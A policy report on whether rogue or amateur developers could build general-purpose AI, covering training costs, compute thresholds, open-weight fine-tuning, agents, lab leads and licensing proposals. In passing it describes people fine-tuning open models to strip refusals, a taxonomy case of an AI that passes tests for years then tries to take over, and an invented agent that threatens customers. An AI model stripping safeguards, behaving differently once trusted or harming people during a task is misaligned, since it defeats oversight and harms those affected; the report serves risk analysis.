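# Rogue and amateur creation of general-purpose AI: the malware analogy and the regulation of developers

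## Who could build a general-purpose AI, and by what routes

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program and explaining a blood test, whereas a chess engine only plays chess. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most capable systems at any given time, which are called frontier models. Much AI regulation assumes that the developer is a company of this sort, with an address and a legal department. Criminals, hobbyists, small groups and some governments write malware (software that damages, spies on or takes over computers), and few of them would seek a regulator's approval first. Some people fear that the same kinds of developers will one day build general-purpose AI.

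How seriously to take that fear depends on what it takes to make such a system. "Making" one can mean several things, with costs ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars to roughly the price of a subscription.

### How a model comes about

A model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training produces the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a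 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then fine-tune it, either by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Fine-tuning normally costs a small fraction of what pretraining did, though the big laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model learns this good behaviour late in training, and anyone who holds the weights, including an outsider, can try to train it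 away.

Whoever holds the weights can also run the model, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Some arithmetic shows why. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a frontier model 10²⁶ FLOP is a fair figure: the largest run known to the research organisation Epoch AI by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, while most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 gets through roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. So a run of 10²⁶ needs

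10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 7,900 years on a single chip. Developers buy time with more chips, and about 29,000 H100s would finish the job in 100 days. Real runs look much like this. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, as Lee (2025) notes in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, by the count of Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The chips normally stand close together, too. Each adjustment of the weights pools the errors that all of them have found, and they swap enormous quantities of data to do it.

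Kimi K3 is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, that it produces, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). At two operations per weight, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so one H100 could in principle produce two thousand tokens a second. The obstacle is memory, because the weights fill about 1.56 terabytes and should all sit in the chips' own fast memory. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so it would take twelve just to hold the weights. *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with the free program vLLM, uses sixteen H200s in two machines, or eight of a newer chip with more memory. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, presumably with paying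 customers in mind.

Running a model is expensive because of the number of customers it serves, so an outsider who wants only one copy would avoid that expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half of its computing that year to serve around a billion users.

Because frontier training needs so much hardware, lawmakers have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give two examples: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP in the American AI Diffusion Framework as it stood in April 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds only as a first filter. It argues that models above a threshold should get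 closer scrutiny, such as tests of the model itself, and that regulators should adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Thresholds mostly miss rogue and amateur developers who download a model that someone else has pretrained.

### Four routes for an outsider

An outsider who wants their own general-purpose AI can train one from scratch, pool hardware with other people to train one, modify an open-weight model, or build an autonomous agent around an existing model. The first two routes use the outsiders' own computing to produce the weights, while the last two mostly rely on a capability that somebody else paid to develop.

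Training from scratch takes money, chips, data and skilled people. Data and methods have become easier to obtain, at least for models below the frontier. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six language models, comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code for each step. The largest of the models has 375 billion weights. Following that recipe costs much less than developing it, because the research has already been done. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than final training runs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the $5.576 million figure for the base model of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that surprised investors in early 2025, also leaves out prior research and trial runs. Somebody who copies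 a published recipe still needs the chips for the final run and can expect a model about as good as the one the recipe produced, and the leading laboratories do not publish their recipes.

Pooling hardware, or decentralised training, replaces the single data centre with computers that are in many places, belong to different people and exchange data over the internet. This divides the cost among the participants but does not reduce the total. Training still takes 7,900 chip-years, and slow connections add to that. To limit delays, each site commonly trains on its own for a while and merges its results with the others' only occasionally. The training data can be the same public data as before. The skill needed is rarer, because the project has to cope with machines that drop out halfway and contributors who may send useless results, and someone has to persuade the chips' owners to take part.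 Bengio and colleagues count decentralised training among the advances that have made AI projects less dependent on large central facilities. This is awkward for regulators, because no single participant need look like an AI developer.

Modifying an open-weight model avoids pretraining. The outsider downloads the weights, rents or buys enough chips to run them, and fine-tunes the model, perhaps to add a speciality or remove its refusals. A competent, patient programmer can do this, sometimes with very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. They cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for one job of this kind, known as distillation, at DeepSeek. Distillation also works on the answers of a model whose weights are secret, so keeping weights secret does not fully prevent it.

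The models an outsider can obtain depend on what others publish, which is now a lot. On its release, Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills. People at home have to settle for less. 爱范儿 estimates that 25 Mac minis, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, would barely hold K3's weights, while a single one runs the small distilled versions of DeepSeek R1. Outsiders can also improve on what they obtain, since good fine-tuning can push a model past the original in some narrow field.

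An agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a page or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the step and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post from the GPT-4 era, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought that language models had little or no agency, but that Auto-GPT, a free program of this kind, had shown how to turn them into goal-driven systems. Models have become far better at long tasks since then.

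Building an agent around an existing model takes ordinary programming and no training data, and it produces no new weights. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the builder needs no chips either and only pays a fee for use. The builder still makes a question-answering model more dangerous by giving it a browser, a bank login and standing instructions. A company that hosts the model can watch the traffic and cut the customer off, but it has no such control over an agent that runs on downloaded weights.

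### Intent and competence

Who would take these routes, and why, is a separate question. Malice and skill vary independently, though discussion of rogue AI tends to picture an evil genius, who has both. The examples below are invented.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | A former laboratory engineer joins a ransomware gang and fine-tunes an open-weight model to break into hospital networks without supervision. | A man with a grudge downloads a model that someone else has stripped of its refusals, adds a ready-made agent program and types in "ruin my old employer". |
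| **Careless** | Three graduate students train an agent to earn money online and leave it running over the holidays with a payment account and no spending limit. | A shopkeeper gives a downloaded agent the shop's email password and tells it to get the unpaid invoices settled; it starts threatening customers. |

In this report, a rogue developer is someone who builds or modifies an AI system to do harm, or who knowingly breaks the rules by doing so. An amateur developer works without the money, staff or safety practice of an established laboratory, and usually without ill intent. One person can be both, like the man with the grudge. The table doesn't fit someone who breaks a licensing law on principle but takes every precaution, because that person is a rogue by definition but neither malicious nor careless. Unlicensed development is a legal category that covers building an AI system without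 a permission the law requires or, where the law requires none, outside any oversight. Much of today's hobby fine-tuning would count.

Bengio treats malice and carelessness as separate problems. Once the recipe for a catastrophically dangerous autonomous system is public, a catastrophe requires only one or a few people with genocidal aims to follow it. The argument about carelessness is less certain. A developer gives a system more autonomy to improve its performance, and the system adopts a harmful intermediate goal while pursuing the goal the developer set. Bengio's examples of such developers are armed forces and companies in fierce competition, not amateurs.

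### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), was an early attempt to map these routes. It sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by what made them dangerous. The cases in the table are Yampolskiy's, and some are exotic.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
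| On purpose | A criminal creates software to run illegal markets | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises it |
| By mistake | The designers give the system goals that clash with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | The system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
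| By itself | The system improves itself and drops its built-in rules along the way | The system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

A rogue developer who trains a model for harm belongs under "on purpose, before deployment". Somebody who strips the safeguards from another developer's open-weight model fits better under "on purpose, after deployment", although one could also call the modified model a new system and classify it under "before deployment". Yampolskiy concedes that the two stages blur, but the question rarely arose in 2015 because nobody was publishing the weights of general-purpose models. Amateurs go in the "by mistake" row, either for a bad design before deployment or for a badly considered order after it. Yampolskiy also anticipates the agent builder in a remark about off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture.

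Yampolskiy argues that deliberate design is the most dangerous path to harmful AI, and treats deliberately harmful systems as descendants of viruses and spyware. Someone who wants a harmful system can build in every other kind of fault as well, he argues, and very little will prevent this until the law recognises the purposeful creation of malevolent AI as a crime. It follows that the worst outcome of malice is at least as bad as the worst outcome of accident, but not that malice is the bigger risk. That depends on how many people try and what they can get hold of. His taxonomy doesn't account for money, chips or skill, so it puts a malicious person with one Mac mini in the cell next to a careless company with 100,000 chips.

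Some people think only a few well-resourced laboratories will be able to build general-purpose AI powerful enough to matter, so regulators should concentrate on them. Others expect cheaper training and published weights to soon put such systems within reach of many actors, including people whom no regulator supervises. A third group thinks controlling developers matters less than building defences that work regardless of who built the attacking system.

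## The view that a few large laboratories will build it

The case for regulating mainly the largest laboratories assumes that dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive systems, and that very few organisations can pay for those. If so, a regulator who watches perhaps ten companies covers most of the risk and can leave alone the many people who train cheaper models, such as a graduate student with a rented chip.

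### Money, chips and people

By July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, now has the highest known training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the data that Our World in Data charts, the seven largest training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, though about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest.

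An outsider could rent the chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip, so the run would cost $100 million to $210 million. GPT-6 Astra's run would cost $1 billion to $2 billion at those prices, although OpenAI presumably has better chips.

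Finding out which training run will work costs much more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimated both costs for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the final runs of the models it released took up only 9.6% of that. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took up 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went on trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data and models that were never released. People who expect a few laboratories to stay ahead take this as evidence that new methods need large experiments, most of which fail, and that only a rich company can afford so many failures.

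But Denain and Wu point out that the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If most of the money buys knowledge of what works, a competitor who picks up that knowledge can avoid most of the spending. One would then expect followers to put a larger share of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax harvested more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai doesn't fit, MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

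The concentration of chips is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). A typical one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about half as much power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, costs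 $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year.

However, Epoch AI estimates that these five companies together probably had under half of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, with OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. On those figures, the world total was between 12 and 17 million H100 equivalents, so at least 5 million or so lay outside the leading laboratories. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Google and Meta use some of the computing outside their laboratories for other products or rent it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A modest number of very large owners have the chips,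 but a customer with enough money can rent a great many of them without being a well-known AI laboratory.

The premise about talent has the least evidence. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million. With annual revenues in the tens of billions, each company must employ thousands of people, far fewer than large technology firms usually do. This could mean that good researchers are rare, or that the work doesn't take many people. Either way, a state could recruit a team of that size, while a hobbyist could not. Employees who change jobs also take their knowledge with them. Skilled staff may matter less as AI does more of the research, but the advantage may then shift to the company with the most chips, because it can run the most automated researchers.

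In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This complicates the argument about cost, because some of those models advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than people assumed, an unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may well have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

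At the rental prices above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs $10 million to $21 million. A successful ransomware gang could conceivably raise that much, but it couldn't easily buy the training method. Anthropic's training runs are cheap partly because of research that nobody outside the company has seen, done on a computing budget of billions of dollars. The disclosure therefore weakens the claim that outsiders can't afford a frontier training run much more than the claim that they can't afford frontier research.

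### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the leading developers can keep their advantage even though training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year.

Their model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* operations, at a rate that depends on the price of hardware. Those operations then yield performance *p*, at a rate that depends on how good the algorithms are:

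*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, and it may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the AI hardware performance a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates give a gain of about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. They account for most of the roughly 200-fold drop in the cost of training one standard image classifier, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

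Such gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget reaches a higher level, and this applies to the richest developer as much as to anyone. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose capability X, say breaking into well-defended networks without human help, requires a model that would initially cost $2 billion to train. Three developers have fixed budgets, and efficiency improves tenfold in each period. The table shows the value of each budget in starting prices, with bold type where the developer first reaches X.

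| Developer and budget | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, $500 million | $500 million | **$5 billion** | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Mid-sized company, $50 million | $50 million | $500 million | **$5 billion** | $50 billion |
| Small collective, $5 million | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million | **$5 billion** |

The access effect is the fall in the price of X from $2 billion to $200 million, then $20 million, then $2 million. The performance effect makes each row rise. By the time the collective reaches X, the laboratory has a model that would have cost a hundred times as much as X at the starting prices, and it has presumably found capabilities that nobody had thought to worry about.

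If efficiency improves by a constant factor *g* each year, the length of the lead follows directly:

lead in years = ln(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) ÷ ln *g*.

If the laboratory's budget is a hundred times the collective's and *g* is 3.6, the laboratory leads by a little over three and a half years. This lead does not depend on the cost of X, so a harder capability delays both by the same amount. Faster progress shortens the lead, which would be two years at a tenfold gain every year.

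Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions. The lead lengthens because large developers have raised their budgets much faster than others. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Secrecy also lengthens the lead. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so followers could no longer count on getting each improvement at the same time as the leaders.

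Other factors shorten the lead. Once extra performance stops being useful, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits, the leader can make no further useful gains and the rest catch up. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone the capability at once, and a thief who steals them gives it to whoever employs the thief. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years. The formula assumes that followers have to train their own models, so it badly overstates the lead over anyone who can download one.

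Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large model. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### Using the lead

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can break into hospital networks. It can warn the government and use the model to find flaws in hospital software, so that hospitals can patch them before weaker models can exploit them. If the capability helps with making pathogens, patching is no use, but governments can still restrict laboratory equipment and require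 DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Where no defence looks feasible, governments have some time to try to slow the spread.

All of this depends on the laboratory noticing what its model can do. Developers often learn this only after the public has had the model for a while, when much of the lead may be gone. This is a strong reason to require large developers to test their models early and report what they find.

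*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed three parts for such oversight. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers.

The first step would be to set standards. Under them, a developer would assess a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it, and let outside experts test it. Whether and how the developer may release the model would depend on the findings. The developer would repeat the assessment as new information came in, since users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

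The second part is registration and reporting, because a regulator can't supervise training that it doesn't know about. Anderljung and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic has since begun to publish some information of this kind voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its own risk staff.

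The third part is enforcement. The mildest option is voluntary certification, which Anderljung and colleagues expect to be insufficient. A stronger option is a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest is to require a licence before a developer releases a frontier model widely, and perhaps before it trains one. Licences for release resemble the approval of medicines. The closest precedents for licences to develop are the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may test them in the United States, and the American programme that registers people who possess certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences would be excessive for the systems of 2023 and wanted to reserve them for activities with evidence of large-scale danger. Several jurisdictions have since put milder parts of the scheme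 into law.

The proposal would benefit companies with legal departments, which can obtain licences more easily, and some of the contributors worked for such companies. The contributors acknowledge that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed firms and that industry could capture the regulator. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the premise about cost carefully.

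Anderljung and colleagues list that premise among their uncertainties, since their scheme partly relies on highly capable models continuing to need large resources. If "millions of actors rather than a handful" had enough resources to build such models, they write, the best approach might change considerably, with more effort going into regulating how people use models and protecting against dangerous uses. They also note that any compute threshold leaves a gap, because someone could take an open model trained with slightly less compute and train it further until the total passed the threshold. They therefore suggest some minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

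The newest proposals depend even more heavily on there being few developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on capability. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan has offered to collaborate on the measurements but objects to parts of the method. Such an agreement could plausibly hold among five companies but not among five thousand, most of which would never have heard of it.

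### The lone inventor

All this would matter less if one brilliant person could discover the missing idea at home. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, calls this the "Rogue Programmer problem", in which a single amoral, misguided, naive or malevolent individual makes the advance that produces general AI. Carlson answers from the history of science that what later looks like a great leap is usually the last step in a long chain of work by many people, and that others tend to make the same advance. Newton invented the differential calculus in 1665 and Leibniz in 1675. The United States exploded an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, followed by fusion bombs in 1952 and 1955 respectively. Carlson describes such feats as large group efforts.

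Nuclear weapons are good evidence for the view that a few large laboratories will build general-purpose AI, since no amateur built a bomb even after the basic physics was public. Newton and Leibniz are an odd choice of example because each worked largely alone, which suggests that an individual can take the last step when the groundwork is ready. Frontier AI resembles the bomb because it needs expensive equipment, but it also resembles calculus because a new training method, once found, may fit on a few pages. Carlson allows for this by making the risk depend on how close the technology is to a single decisive advance, which he says nobody can reliably measure.

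Carlson also worries about two cases. A Chinese scientist edited the genes of human eggs with techniques that others had developed and freely shared, ignoring objections that the scientific community could not enforce. The maker of a robot that received Saudi citizenship promised human-level intelligence within five to ten years. Carlson doubts that the robot's maker could invent the necessary technology, but thinks he would happily combine other people's inventions. Both cases involve somebody who finishes or misuses a group's work, much like a programmer who downloads an open-weight model. The history is therefore evidence against one person inventing frontier AI, but it gives little reason to doubt that one person could modify it.

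### First, but not the only one

Critics can accept nearly everything above and still reject the conclusion, because even if large laboratories reach each dangerous capability first, the access effect guarantees that others will reach it later. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it. An outside group took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. If one careless or malicious developer is enough for a disaster, regulating the pioneers mostly just keeps them from causing one in the first few years, before others have the same capability.

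People who favour concentrating on large laboratories can reasonably reply that the pioneers' decisions largely determine how soon others follow. A company that keeps its weights and methods secret forces a follower to repeat the expensive work. By the time the follower succeeds, defenders have had years to prepare and have much stronger models. Even where better models no longer help, the large companies can run far more copies.

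The strength of this reply depends on the type of danger. It works reasonably well for hacking, where a defender with a better model can find and fix a flaw first, provided somebody installs the fix. It works badly for an engineered pathogen, because even a better model may not find a cure in time. It may fail for an AI system that nobody can control. Pilz and colleagues concede that if models above some level of performance are inherently uncontrollable, a responsible laboratory can decline to deploy one, but falling costs will still put one within reach of somebody less responsible.

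In the example above, if the large laboratory stops at period 1 because capability X frightens it, the mid-sized company catches up in period 2 and the collective in period 3. The laboratory has then lost its lead, and the stronger models that were supposed to provide the defence don't exist. A pause by the leading laboratories could still be worthwhile if they spent it learning to control such systems. But Pilz and colleagues accept that a long pause would probably need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing. That means supervising many developers who were never near the frontier.

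## The view that many actors will be able to build it

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe kind. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Bergal published the piece in March 2020, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and was extrapolating from the machine learning of the time. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, and knowledge spread quickly because researchers tended to be open about their work.

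Bergal thought the scenario was most likely if unsafe AGI is considerably easier to build than safe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on chips, if the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. More than six years later, some of these conditions look more likely to hold than others.

### Bergal's conditions in 2026

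The evidence that unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI has grown. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, whereas nobody has a cheap and dependable way to make a highly capable model safe. Kaplan still gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The thousands of modified models are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though, because each began as a capable model that somebody else had built.

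Software also looks more important than it did. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than more computing, IT之家 reports, and the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of overall progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. But researchers need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

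(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Under these assumed exponents, a group with all of a leading laboratory's talent but a hundredth of its computing power for experiments would progress about an eighth as fast. If it also had only a hundredth of the talent, it would progress a hundredth as fast.

A small developer may not gain much from a discovery even after learning of it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the network for each word might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this effect matters little to whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, but it could matter more to somebody with ten chips.

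Individuals can do more computing than in 2020 but have fallen further behind the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) shows that the processing power of MacBooks and of Nvidia's data-centre chips has risen steadily. The leading developers' computing has grown much faster, with Anthropic's spending on it growing about fourfold a year by You's estimate. The growing gap is reassuring if danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from reaching some fixed level of capability.

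Secrecy is the condition that has changed most. Bergal worried that laboratories would stay open because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. The leading American companies have since become secretive, even towards evaluators they invite in. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Several other companies, however, now give away strong models on purpose, whereas the leaks Bergal had in mind involved theft or the extortion of researchers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests.

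### Easy nukes

The phrase "vulnerable world" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

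Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might eventually have found the political will to confiscate glass and batteries.

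Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

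Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is very likely to cause devastation. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still fall into this class. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same people could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years.

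Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want such devastation, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or a million, and Bostrom spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. Halving the number of these people lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which removes a tenth of the dangerous cases if the uncertainty covers three orders and a twentieth if it covers six.

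Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He mentions AI only in passing, as one possible source of weapons that reward the state that strikes first. Bergal and others went further and treated AI as a possible case of easy nukes. To fit that case, a model must be both catastrophically dangerous and easy to obtain. The open-weight models of 2026 are plainly easy to obtain but not clearly catastrophically dangerous. AI could be worse than Bostrom's example in one respect, because an amateur might release a harmful agent by accident, whereas blowing up a city with a home-made bomb would be deliberate.

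### The unilateralist's curse

The problem remains even if every actor means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, and some estimates are too high. If the step is harmful, anyone who overestimates its value badly enough will take it, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so because he thought a few would do little harm and provide "a touch of home".

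In the model, each agent's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If *V* is negative, an agent wrongly judges the step to be worthwhile with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* agents whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

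The decision to publish a model's weights fits this pattern closely. A dozen companies may each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and each may sincerely weigh the benefits to research against the danger. The most optimistic company decides for all of them, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

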